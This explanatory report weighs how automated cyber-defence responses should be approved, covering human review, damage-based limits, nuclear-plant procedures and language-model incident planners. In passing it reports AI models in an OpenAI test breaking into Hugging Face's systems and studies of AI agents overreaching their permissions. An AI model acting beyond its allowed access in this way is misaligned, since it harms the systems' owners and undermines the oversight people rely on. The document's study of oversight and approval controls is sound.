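Deliberate triggering undermines the main check on advance approval, counting how often past alerts were real. The company's 50 old alerts show how the ransomware rule performed when nobody was trying to fool it. Once an attacker learns the rule, he decides when it fires, and the old 80% rate no longer applies. A reviewer might later correctly log the alert as a real attack, even though the isolation was what the attacker wanted.

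A person in the loop makes this harder. An analyst who sees twenty managers' accounts locked in the same minute may guess what is going on and find another response. But people can be manipulated too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that tire reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. Axelsson recalls similar old advice for burglars, that the best time to tamper with a building's alarm is during working hours, when staff who are used to false alarms are more likely to ignore one.

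### Who answers for an old approval

Suppose the backup job triggers the playbook, which isolates the order server and stops sales for half a day. The security manager had approved isolation for ransomware, which this was not. The engineer built the 300-file rule as the manager had accepted it. The administrator changed a backup, which is part of his job, and the analyst was asleep. All of them behaved reasonably, and nobody decided to take the order server offline. If an analyst had approved the isolation that night, the company would at least know whom to ask why it was done.

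*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), dates the five countries' guidance to 1 May 2026. The guidance covers AI agents, not playbooks with fixed steps, but the agencies describe much the same difficulty. When several agents each make part of a decision, it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused an error, and so who is responsible. The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. They also want a human to approve high-impact actions in advance, and checkpoints where mistakes have serious consequences, as with system resets or the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

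The agencies warn that an attacker can exploit a "stale" permission if software checks it only at startup, and they recommend checking again at each request. A playbook's standing approval can go stale in the same way, for instance if it was granted in January for a spare machine that handles every order by March.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre turned the guidance into questions that a company should answer before it deploys an agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the questions are who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors its behaviour, who reviews incidents, and who can stop it. The invented company could answer only some of these about its own playbook.

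Separate guidance covers AI as a tool of cyber defence, which is closer to incident response. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published its edition on 27 May. A joint edition with Canada, New Zealand and the UK followed on 12 August, with no American agency among its authors (NCSC-NZ, *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*, 2026). NCSC-NZ's summary of the August edition describes human oversight as essential. The May text is more detailed, calling for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions" and limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible".

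Isolating a laptop meets both descriptions. It changes the machine's state, which calls for a person, but it is also narrow, preapproved and reversible, which allows the software to go ahead. The Directorate doesn't explain which takes precedence. It envisages AI running several playbooks at once during a surge of incidents, with people overseeing the high-impact decisions, so it evidently accepts some advance approval. Advocates of a human decision can cite the Directorate to support requiring one before disruptive action on the order database, but hardly before isolating every laptop.

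The May text also states that accountability should remain with "the human cyber defender", which could mean the analyst on duty or the manager who signed the approval. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* reports that a March 2026 change to Australia's Information Security Manual requires boards or executive committees to ensure that AI is secure, controllable and under human supervision. A board that answers for the policy still can't explain why a particular server went offline. A company that keeps advance approval could narrow this gap by naming an owner for each playbook, who reviews every run and has the authority to switch the playbook off.

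After AI models in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a statement on 24 July calling for clear approval points before higher-risk activities. It also said people should be able to review, audit and, where necessary, reverse AI-driven actions.

### How well people review

An approval step adds judgement only if the reviewer assesses the action. If an analyst gets 30 seconds and a prompt that gives only a server's number, her name in the log shows who approved the action but is little evidence that she assessed it.

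*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closest to testing the two approaches against each other, although it studied users of AI agents, not security staff. Some participants approved or refused the agent's actions as they came up. Others wrote permission policies in advance, which could still refer some actions back to them. In the initial randomised sample of 94 people, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the agent should have done) than case-by-case decisions did. Only 16 people were in the policy group, so the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 40 points.

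That result favours deciding case by case, but the people who did so still approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. The policy group approved 67%, but saw only the actions that the policies had sent back, so the higher figure doesn't show that writing a policy makes people careless. If analysts performed like the case-by-case group, they would stop about three in five wrongful isolations and approve the rest.

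Part of the problem is approval fatigue, in which people who face too many requests start to approve them without looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the software approve actions automatically, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command without its effect on the files. Because the study covered only reports of problems, it can't show how often review works. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to get on with the work, and shouldn't be taken as a sign of growing trust.

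People also defer to machines when they have time to think. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured it among medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the AI's advice led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must be higher.

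Training may help people reject wrong advice from an AI system. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants did identification tasks with such advice. When it was wrong on an easy task, cadets at the US Military Academy followed it an estimated 8% of the time, compared with an estimated 18% for members of the public, though cadets differ from the public in more than training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI when the correction took extra work. Refusing an action on an approval screen can also take extra work, since approving takes one click and a refusal may require a phone call.

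None of these experiments tested security analysts deciding on containment. The nearest evidence is in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes researchers who spent over a year in a security operations centre, where analysts handle alerts, and built an AI assistant there. Analysts used it during the last four months, and in more than 90% of cases they reused its output in the report that closed the ticket. This shows that they relied on the assistant, but not that they made mistakes by doing so, because the output may well have been right, especially as most tickets were of little interest. Analysts may be warier at first, as they were in the simulated centre of *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), where they began by checking everything by hand.

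Even a careful reviewer can be too late, because intruders move quickly to other machines. Peter Anstee, a senior cyber policy official in Australia's Department of Home Affairs, described to Breaking Defense the same worry about whether human decisions can ever keep up with an AI-guided attack.

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these failures come from asking too often and explaining too little. The analyst would learn from a better request that the server takes every order, that its administrator changed the backup yesterday, and how long reconnection would take. She would also get fewer requests if the company asked her only about actions that could do serious damage. Oversight can also shift from approving each action to interrupting when needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users of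 AI agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agents more often. Interrupting works less well for containment because the disruption begins as soon as the command runs.

A company can also test its reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether people catch them, and moving people between tasks before their attention fades. The invented company might occasionally send its analysts a fake request to isolate a server that is plainly running a backup. If they approve most of these, their review is delaying every real request while adding very little judgement.

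## The case for setting limits by what an action can damage

A company could approve automated actions according to the damage they might do, rather than the category of threat. The software could then take any action whose worst plausible damage is small and easy to reverse, whatever caused the alert. Actions that could do more damage would need a person's approval, and the software would be unable to take some actions at all.

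For the invented company, a limit based on damage would matter most on the day its AI agent began to copy customer records and no playbook started. Under such a limit, the software could suspend the agent's account at once, because suspension stops nothing essential and takes minutes to undo. An analyst could work out afterwards whether an outsider had stolen the credentials.

Under the cost formula, acting at once is cheaper than waiting when the probability of a real attack exceeds D ÷ (D + h·t). For a laptop, where a mistaken action costs £400 (D) and waiting risks £6,000 of harm (h·t), this threshold is about 6%. If a mistaken action costs only £20, the threshold falls to about 0.3%, so the software can act with very little information about the cause.

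### The NCSC's argument about defensive AI

In *One does not simply defend agentically*, a blog post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 21 September 2026, Dave Chismon makes a cautious case for judging defensive actions by their risk. Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, begins with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

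Martin (2026) argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that automated software works well when it gets a clear signal of success. An attacker's tools get one, for example, when malware contacts its controller. Defensive work often has no clear state of success. If a quiet week follows a new firewall rule, the rule may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack to stop.

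Mistakes also have worse consequences for defenders than for attackers. An attack that goes wrong may just fail, but defenders are changing systems that people are using. Chismon's examples are a patch that takes down the VPN, the encrypted connection that lets staff work remotely, and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. He writes that a botched defence that brings down the company's IT would seem much like an attack to some board members, except that they would have someone to blame. He concludes that a human has to weigh each action and be accountable for it.

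The argument so far favours human approval, but Chismon also wants defenders to work out which actions carry little enough risk to automate. The NCSC offers a framework for this with five factors, which Martin lists without defining. Presumably, reach is how many systems an action touches, impact is how badly it affects each one, criticality is how important those systems are, predictability is how well anyone can foresee the result, and reversibility is how easily staff can undo it. Reach and impact can differ widely. For example, blocking an obscure web address for a whole company reaches every laptop but affects almost none of them.

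The lowest-risk tasks often involve advising a human without touching a system, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Chismon suggests, for example, having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts. He also says that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is still an unsolved problem. Isolating a laptop changes a live system, so his argument does not show that software should do even that without human approval.

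Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology firm Dariel, tells IT-Online that organisations should decide how much to automate based on the consequences of each action. He would let software gather evidence or isolate one machine with little or no approval. He would give it less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, have wider effects, or change who has access to what.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs disputes Chismon's contrast between attackers and defenders. In Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, he argues that attackers can't give an AI agent broad access and walk away, because an agent that scans the wrong target may lead to their arrest. A defender whose AI breaks a VPN faces an outage review, discipline or perhaps a lawsuit. Krell thinks organisations can reduce this problem by approving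 classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, with a clear owner for each system and a tested way to undo each action. Neither he nor Slankamenac offers data on how well such a scheme works.

### Scoring five actions

A company could turn these ideas into a scoring rule. The one below is an illustration, not the NCSC's method. It scores each action from 1 to 3 on three measures, based on the worst plausible result if the action is a mistake.

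| Score | Systems that lose something they use | Time until normal work resumes | Critical services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Under an hour | Unaffected |
| 2 | 6 to 100 | An hour to a day | Slower or partly unavailable |
| 3 | More than 100 | More than a day | Stopped |

The time includes how long it takes someone to notice the mistake, since a laptop that IT can reconnect in one minute may still be offline all night. The company's leaders have to decide which services are critical, and Slankamenac also assigns that decision to leadership. In the invented company, the leaders name only order-taking as critical.

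The software may take an action automatically if the action scores 1 on all three measures. If the highest score is 2, the software needs approval from the on-call analyst, and if the highest score is 3, it needs approval from the owner of the affected service. The company bars the software from taking any action that nobody can fully undo, although a person may still carry it out by hand. The company uses the highest score because two low scores could offset a high one in a total or an average. If nobody knows how an action scores on one of the measures, it scores 3. Krell likewise wants human approval for changes whose impact is uncertain.

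| Action | Systems | Time | Orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one laptop | 1 laptop (1) | 40 minutes (1) | Unaffected (1) | Automatic |
| Block a web address for the whole company | 4 laptops (1) | 30 minutes (1) | Unaffected (1) | Automatic |
| Suspend the AI agent's account | 1 account (1) | 20 minutes (1) | Unaffected (1) | Automatic |
| Isolate the order database's server | 600 laptops (3) | Half a day (2) | Stopped (3) | Ask the service's owner |
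| Wipe one laptop's disk | 1 laptop (1) | Never, for files with no backup | Unaffected (1) | Forbidden |

The block applies to all 2,000 laptops, but only four contacted the address in the past month, so only those four would be likely to lose anything. If the company counted all 2,000, the software would have to ask before blocking even a known malicious site, which Slankamenac thinks it can do within seconds when the evidence is clear. Suspending the AI agent leaves customers waiting for a human to answer their questions, which the leaders have decided is tolerable. Wiping a disk affects one employee, but the company forbids it because she would permanently lose her unsaved work.

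The company's week would have gone better under these limits. The software would still have isolated the salesman's laptop. When the new backup job triggered the ransomware rule, the software would have had to ask the order server's owner, who could have phoned the administrator. It could also have suspended the AI agent's account without first identifying the type of attack, or whether there was one.

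That last result depends on something raising an alert about the copying. A limit on damage settles what the software may do, but the company still needs a rule for when the software should act. That rule need not require a diagnosis, but it must require evidence that something is wrong. If the software isolated a laptop for each of the 1,000 or so daily false alerts from Axelsson's imaginary detector, the mistakes would cost £400,000 a day.

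The limits also need enforcement. Slankamenac advises organisations to build them into accounts and workflows, because an AI agent will probably follow a written instruction but might not. If software should never delete infrastructure, the account it runs under should not have permission to delete anything. This also applies to a SOAR platform that runs fixed playbooks, since an engineer can add a bad step by mistake. If an action needs approval, the workflow should be unable to continue without it.

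The NCSC's May 2026 guidance on AI agents recommends using temporary credentials and withdrawing extra access once a task is complete, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. To follow this, the company could give the platform a credential after the owner approves, one that works only on the order server and expires after ten minutes.

### Why the total needs a limit too

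Isolating one laptop scores 1 on every measure, and so does isolating each laptop after it. If the software isolates 200 laptops in a morning, including most of the sales team's, the company can no longer take orders, although nobody has touched the order server. Even if the costs simply add up, 200 mistaken isolations cost £80,000, and 250 cost £100,000, as much as wrongly isolating the order server, which the software may not do without asking.

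A low error rate does not prevent this. Slankamenac imagines leaders accepting that perhaps 1% or 2% of automatic actions will be false positives that someone has to reverse by hand. If the software takes 10,000 actions a year and 2% are wrong, it makes 200 mistakes. The help desk can cope with about four a week, but if all 200 happen on one day, the business stops, even though the annual error rate is the same. Mistakes do tend to cluster, as they did when Microsoft Defender deleted customers' shortcuts.

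The company therefore needs a cap on how many automatic actions can be in force at the same time. It can calculate the cap by dividing the loss it will accept without anyone's approval by the cost of one mistaken action. If it will accept a loss of £8,000, and mistakenly isolating a laptop costs £400, the software may keep up to 20 laptops isolated at once.

A cap on laptop isolations has to cover every isolation that nobody has yet reversed or confirmed, because a limit of 20 new isolations an hour would still allow 200 in ten hours. All the security tools also have to share one count. Otherwise the SOAR platform, Microsoft Defender and an outside security provider could each isolate 20 laptops, for a total of 60.

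A single number can also understate the damage from a combination of actions. If the company has two login servers and either can handle every login alone, isolating one is harmless, but isolating both locks everyone out. The software should therefore recalculate an action's score to account for the actions it has already taken. The company may also want separate caps for small teams such as payroll.

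The cap would hold the software back when the company most needs it to isolate laptops. If an outbreak really had reached 200 laptops, the software would isolate 20 and wait. An attacker who knew this could use up the cap by making 20 unimportant laptops look infected, and then attack the others.

One remedy is to page a manager once the software has used half its allowance, and let her raise the cap for that incident. She would have to decide whether ten isolations in five minutes came from a spreading attack or a faulty rule, rather than consider 20 laptops one at a time. The cause of the isolations is probably easier to investigate than whether a particular laptop is infected.

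### How nuclear plants stopped relying on diagnosis

Nuclear engineers have also had to decide whether an emergency response should wait for a diagnosis. On 28 March 1979, a serious accident began at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the accident found that mechanical malfunctions started it and human errors made it much worse.

The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, stopped working. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open, so cooling water drained out of the reactor system. A light in the control room showed only the command to close the valve, so the valve appeared to have shut. Another instrument made the system appear to hold too much water, so the operators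 cut back the emergency supply. Without enough water around it, part of the reactor's core melted.

Before the accident, plants had a separate emergency procedure for each initiating event. samsinn-wikis' *Operating experience*, an unsigned technical wiki, gives "loss of feedwater" and a small leak of coolant as examples. Operators had to identify the event before they could choose a procedure. If they misidentified it, they could follow the procedure correctly and still make the accident worse. Likewise, a security playbook triggered by a false match can run correctly and still make an incident worse.

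The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, required plants to rewrite these procedures. NRC's *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1983) calls for procedures organised around functions, which would help operators deal with many different initiating events, and with further failures or operator errors, "without the need to diagnose specific events". A function here is something the plant must keep doing to stay safe. The same document requires a control-room display with information on at least five:

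- reactivity control, which keeps the nuclear chain reaction in check
- core cooling and the removal of heat from the reactor's cooling circuit
- the integrity of the reactor coolant system, meaning that its vessel and pipes don't leak
- radioactivity control
- conditions in the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor (no relation to containment in the security sense)

An operator who sees a reactor core losing cooling can start to restore it before anyone knows whether the water is escaping through a valve or a broken pipe. This works because different causes threaten the same few functions, such as cooling, and the steps that protect a function are often the same whatever the cause.

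The plants had to do a lot of analysis first. The NRC told them to re-examine possible accidents, write technical guidelines from the results, base the new procedures on those guidelines and train their operators. They also had to explain in writing why the display's readings were enough to judge each function in a wide range of events, and operators had to be able to respond without the display. A company that simply declares laptop isolation harmless has done no comparable analysis.

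Some diagnosis remained. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes operators who check that the automatic protection has worked, then follow a fixed logical process to choose a procedure. The procedures let them start responding without spending time diagnosing the event or recalling a memorised response. In its review plan, the NRC (2005) still asks plants that write their own technical guidelines to order the steps so that operators can act before they have diagnosed the specific event.

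### How well the new procedures worked

The change took years, and some plants did it badly. The NRC began to audit the new procedures in 1984, according to its *Task HF4*. In August 1986 it warned the industry that many plants did not appear to be developing or introducing them properly. By early 1988 its staff had shifted their focus from whether plants followed their own plans for writing the procedures to whether the procedures were technically sound and usable by operators. The staff then used the results from 28 plants to design inspections for the rest.

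The figures for the benefit are weak evidence. NRC's *Task I.C* estimates that better plant procedures of all kinds would cut the frequency of core melts by about 28%. For one common type of reactor, this meant a fall from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000 years of operation. The analysts simply assumed that the procedures would reduce human error by 30%, and that the emergency procedures would account for about three-quarters of the benefit. The estimate therefore shows how much a reduction in human error would lower the frequency of core melts, but it is not evidence that the new procedures reduced error.

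*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a review of the new approach by NRC contractors, concludes that procedures based on symptoms or functions could in theory be effective. But it also finds that different accidents can produce similar symptoms, so operators who watch only a few of these may reach an ambiguous diagnosis and respond ineffectively. The contractors' answer was to work through possible accident sequences in advance, using diagrams of what operators might do at each stage, to check that the guidance would lead to the right response. The invented company would have benefited from the same exercise, since its backup job and real ransomware looked alike in the logs.

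### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a fault in a reactor, an intruder can adapt to the response. If he learns that the ransomware rule fires at 300 files a minute, he can encrypt 250. He can also provoke a response on purpose, or settle on the order server because the software needs approval before isolating it. If a laptop he controls goes offline, he knows that somebody has seen him, and he may start encrypting everything else that night instead of next week. Isolating the laptop scored 1 on every measure, but the scores did not account for how he would react.

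Reactor operators also have a fairly clear idea of what safety requires, which is to stop the chain reaction, keep the core cool and keep radioactive material inside. These aims rarely conflict, whereas a company's often do. For example, disconnecting the order server may protect customer records, but it stops sales. A company's network also changes from week to week, so an analysis of its possible failures goes out of date much sooner than one for a power plant.

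The nuclear procedures do not restrict operators to small steps, either. Operators may have to do something drastic when a critical function is in danger, so the precedent gives little support to limiting the damage an action can do. It is good evidence that experts in another dangerous field thought it wise to act before they knew the cause, but it concerns trained people in a control room, not software that acts alone.

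A company could still borrow the idea of watching functions. The invented company might name three: taking orders, keeping customer records inside the company, and restoring its data from backups. Within the first hour of the unexplained copying, its ability to keep customer records inside the company was already in doubt, although nobody could say who or what was responsible.

### When small actions are too weak

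An action that disrupts very little may also prevent very little. If it stops only a share e of the harm, acting is cheaper than waiting when

p > D ÷ (D + e·h·t)

The £20 action might be a block on one web address. If it stops all £6,000 of harm, the threshold is about 0.3%. If the attacker has a hundred other addresses and the block stops only 1% of the harm, the benefit is £60 and the threshold rises to 25%. Cheap actions can therefore be a poor response to an uncertain alert, and a long run of them may look like an active defence while the attack continues, as it did at the Argentine healthcare organisation after the first block.

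Serious attacks expose a larger problem. Suppose real ransomware starts to encrypt the order database and does £2,000 of harm a minute. The actions the software may take alone, such as suspending an account or blocking an address, don't stop malware already running on the server. Isolating the server would at least keep the malware from spreading, but the software has to ask the owner first, who answers after 30 minutes.

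If p is 0.8 and isolation would stop the harm, waiting costs an average of 0.8 × £2,000 × 30, or £48,000. Acting at once costs an average of 0.2 × £100,000, or £20,000. The limit on damage costs the company an average of £28,000 here because it depends only on D, not on how much harm the attack is doing or how likely it is to be real. Approval by threat category takes both into account, at least for threats that people have seen before.

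Supporters of damage limits can answer that the company could let the software take small actions against anything suspicious and also approve a few larger ones in advance for well-documented threats. For example, the owner might approve isolating the order server if three independent detectors report ransomware and nobody answers the phone within ten minutes. That would bring back the risk of a false match, but only for actions the owner had considered one by one.

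### Proving that an action is low-risk

The method depends on accurate scores, and a company can easily get them wrong. Suppose one of its 2,000 laptops prints every shipping label in the warehouse. The inventory lists it as an ordinary laptop, so isolating it scores 1 on every measure. If the software isolates it on a Friday night, the company can't ship any parcels on Saturday.

If 1% of laptops have a hidden role of this kind, and wrongly isolating one of those costs £100,000, the average cost of a mistaken isolation rises from £400 to about £1,400 (0.99 × 400 + 0.01 × 100,000). The probability above which the software should act then rises from about 6% to 19%. Software still using the 6% threshold would act on every alert between those two figures, when it should not. There are no published figures on how common such machines are.

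Rik Ferguson of Forescout says in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that AI cannot compensate for incomplete knowledge of what is on the network or for unclear ownership of cyber risk. A limit set by threat category also depends on this knowledge, but a damage limit depends on it more because it has no other safeguard. If the software misjudges what the warehouse laptop does, nothing about the alert will correct the mistake.

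According to ITPro, Chismon says more research is needed on how to prove deterministically that "low risk" actions really are low risk. Such a proof would rule out harmful results, which a good record can't do because it shows only that they have been rare so far.

Using a firewall rule to close a route is harmless only if no client uses it, so an organisation has to know all the routes by which clients connect to its systems. AI might confirm this by analysing traffic logs, but a month of logs can miss a quarterly tax filing. The organisation could keep logs for a full year, though even those could miss a backup connection that staff use only when the main one fails.

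The second question is whether AI can analyse a program, including its compiled code, and determine exactly which network calls it could make. This would cover calls that the program has not made yet, which logs cannot. No method can do this exactly for every program. An analysis can err on the safe side by listing calls that may never happen. But if the program reads its addresses from a settings file, the list may include every possible address, and the company would have to check the file as well.

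Meanwhile, a company can test its scores in cruder ways. It can isolate a sample of laptops during a quiet hour, with their users' agreement, and see who complains. It can ask each system's owner to confirm the score every quarter, and raise the score of any machine that nobody claims. An isolation that expires automatically after an hour limits the harm from the remaining mistakes, but it also releases an infected laptop unless somebody renews the isolation. These measures don't provide the proof that Chismon asks for, but they would probably have revealed the warehouse laptop.

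If researchers can supply such proofs, Chismon expects defenders to feel confident automating more, including the routine work of closing off parts of a system that attackers could use. This matters to the NCSC because it is building Cyber Shield, a planned national system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. In October 2026 the NCSC announced a new AI chapter in its research problem book, a list of open questions for researchers. The following month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, it still expected defensive AI programmes to take time to mature and told organisations to put basic security first.

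## The case for letting AI agents plan responses to unfamiliar threats

A damage limit restricts which actions the software may take, but doesn't identify which of them would help. When the invented company's AI agent began to copy customer records, suspending its account would have stopped the copying only if the copying depended on that account. If an intruder had already used the agent to create a second account, the company would have needed a different response, which none of its playbooks contained.

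Supporters of AI planning want software to work out a response from the evidence and the company's goals. In this case, the evidence would include which records left, where they went, and what the agent had read just before it started exporting them. The goals would be to keep customer records inside the company and to keep taking orders. The software might consider suspending the account, blocking the export tool, or limiting the tool to ten records an hour. It would then predict the effect of each option and choose one.

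### Why a written list falls behind

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) argue in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* that playbooks are hard to keep up to date as threats and systems change, because security experts have to configure them. Detection rules have a similar weakness. Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025) write in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* that traditional rule-based systems often miss stealthy intruders and attacks on previously unreported flaws.

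Attackers can also combine old techniques in new ways. An attacker who knows 20 techniques and uses four different ones in any order has 116,280 possible attacks, too many to write a playbook for each. A playbook can still help if it matches only one step of an attack. If one step is encrypting files, for example, the ransomware playbook can respond to it whatever came before. The case for planning is therefore strongest when no step has a suitable playbook, as with the copied records.

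### Planning with a language model

Hammar and colleagues further trained DeepSeek-R1-14B, a fairly small open model, on 68,000 examples of incident data paired with correct answers. Their planner tracks recovery with six yes-or-no questions: whether someone has contained the attack, assessed its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, fixed the weakness and restored services.

1. The software collects the logs and a description of the network. It looks up any suspicious addresses or vulnerability numbers in online threat databases.
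2. The model proposes three possible next actions.
3. For each action, the model predicts which of the six answers would become "yes". It then simulates further actions until all six are "yes", and repeats the simulation to get an average.
4. The software picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery and returns to step 2.

The lookup in step 1 helps with threats that appeared after the model's training. In the researchers' example, a model trained on data up to 2020 has to respond to a flaw catalogued in 2021. The model alone suggests only isolating the machine, but with the lookup it suggests fixes for that flaw. This works because somebody had already published the fixes. A database would have contained nothing to explain why the company's own AI agent was copying records.

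The simulations in steps 3 and 4 are meant to catch hallucinations, a term that usually means plausible but false output from a language model. Hammar and colleagues define a hallucinated action as one that doesn't bring recovery any closer, such as patching a flaw the server doesn't have.

The planner was tested on 25 incidents from four public datasets, plus five false alarms, and compared with three much larger general-purpose models. "Recovery time" is the number of actions in the plan, and an action with unnecessary parts counts as two.

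| | Average recovery time | Plans that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The trained planner | 13.46 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.21 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 4.2% |

The planner's recovery time was 17% shorter than Gemini's and 22% shorter than o3's. It also had fewer failed plans than Gemini, but the difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The researchers measured recovery time in actions, not minutes, so the results don't show that the planner would stop an attack sooner.

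The researchers also report that 8.4% of the planner's actions were ineffective, but this figure may be a count rather than a percentage. In all 20 rows of their results, across different models and datasets, recovery time exceeds the ineffective-action figure by about five. That would make sense if each incident needed about five useful steps and the figure counted the wasted ones. If so, ineffective actions made up more than half of the planner's average recovery time.

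### Whether the test incidents were new

The 25 incidents were held-out examples of known types. They include ransomware, denial of service and break-ins through well-known software flaws, all from datasets dated 2014 to 2024. The training set grew from 500 examples that the researchers built from attacks on their own test network. Three of the flaws they exploited there, including Shellshock, also appear in one of the four test datasets. The planner failed least often on that dataset, at 0.4%, but the general-purpose models also failed least often there, so its incidents may be easier.

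The scoring also leaves out much of what a company cares about. In one test incident, ransomware has infected a server, and the correct plan includes disconnecting the server, wiping its disk and restoring its data from a backup, each of which counts as one step. Minimising steps does not lead a planner to handle the order database more carefully than a laptop, or to avoid a wipe that the invented company forbids its software to perform.

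### What the mathematical guarantee requires

Hammar and colleagues prove that their planner will not choose a useless action if at least one of its candidates is useful, it runs enough simulations, and

δ > 2 · η · J · (J′ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest reduction in expected recovery time that any useful action achieves. η measures how much the model's predictions differ from what would really happen, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong). J is the longest expected recovery time from any stage of the incident, and J′ is the model's estimate of it.

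If J and J′ are both 13 steps and δ is one step, η must be below 1 ÷ (2 × 13 × 14), or about 0.003, so the model's predictions must be almost perfect. A planner that misses this threshold may still choose well, but it loses the guarantee. The researchers suggest estimating η by comparing the model's predictions with records of past incidents. No such records exist for an unfamiliar attack, so nobody would know whether the guarantee applied.

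More candidates should also help. If each has an independent 20% chance of being useless, three candidates will all be useless only 0.8% of the time. In the tests, though, hallucinations fell roughly in a straight line as the researchers added candidates, much more slowly than this calculation implies. They attribute the gap to running only three simulations for each candidate. Shared mistakes could also slow the decline, since a model that misunderstands an attack may propose three useless actions and predict that all of them will work.

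### Making the planner hold back

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, let the planner decline to choose any action when its own predictions disagree. The model predicts the remaining recovery time after each of three candidates. The software then calculates a consistency score:

λ = exp(−0.9 × the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean)

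If the model predicts 10, 11 and 12 steps, the average squared distance is 2/3 and λ is about 0.55. The researchers require λ to be above 0.9, so the planner does not act. Whole-number predictions pass only if all three are identical.

When the planner declines to act, it gets feedback on the action it would have chosen, either by testing it in a digital twin (a virtual copy of the network) or by asking a security expert. The software adds this feedback to the model's instructions, and the model proposes three new candidate actions.

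On 25 incidents from the same four datasets, the planner's recovery time averaged 12.02 steps, against 16.21 for Gemini. Without the option to decline, its hallucination rate rose from 2% to 6%. The planner requested feedback an average of 2.24 times, of which 1.13 were unnecessary. The comparison with Gemini gives the planner an advantage, because the feedback it received explained why an action would or would not work. Gemini apparently received no such feedback, since its average is identical to the one in the 2025 paper.

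The researchers collected 100 cases in which the planner would have picked a useless action, and set the threshold so that no more than 5% of such cases should pass. This limit holds only if new cases resemble those 100. The model may also be consistently wrong about an unfamiliar attack, in which case its answer will pass the check and it will not ask for help.

Both papers present the planner as a tool for advising human operators. In 2025 Hammar and colleagues recommended that, in most cases, a person validate its actions before anyone carries them out. But they rejected having an operator check every action for hallucinations, because that would defeat the purpose of the software. The two positions are consistent if the operator reviews a plan that the software has already filtered. She would decide sooner than if she started from raw logs, though the papers don't measure by how much.

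### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains software by rewarding it for good results. The software defends a simulated network, for example by restoring a computer to a known good state or blocking a connection. It then receives data on some of the effects, and a score that adds points for security and subtracts them for disruption. Over many simulated attacks, it learns which action to take in which circumstances.

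Huang, Robin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

where r₁ is the score at the first step, r₂ the score at the second, and so on. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that isolating the order server would prevent a loss of 30 points at every step. The isolation is worth 30 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 300 points, so the software learns to do it if a stopped order system costs 100 points in total, but not if it costs 400. People still decide how much an interruption matters, but they do it when they write the scoring rules.

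Hammar and colleagues compared their 2025 language-model planner with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular form of reinforcement learning, on two simulated incidents. One came from CAGE-2, a standard test in which a skilled intruder works through a company's network. The two methods had similar recovery times and failure rates, but the planner took fewer ineffective actions in CAGE-2.

PPO trained for roughly 10 to 20 minutes on each incident before the researchers scored it on that incident, so the comparison doesn't measure how PPO handles an attacker that wasn't in its training. Researchers would have to train it against some attackers and test it against others to measure that.

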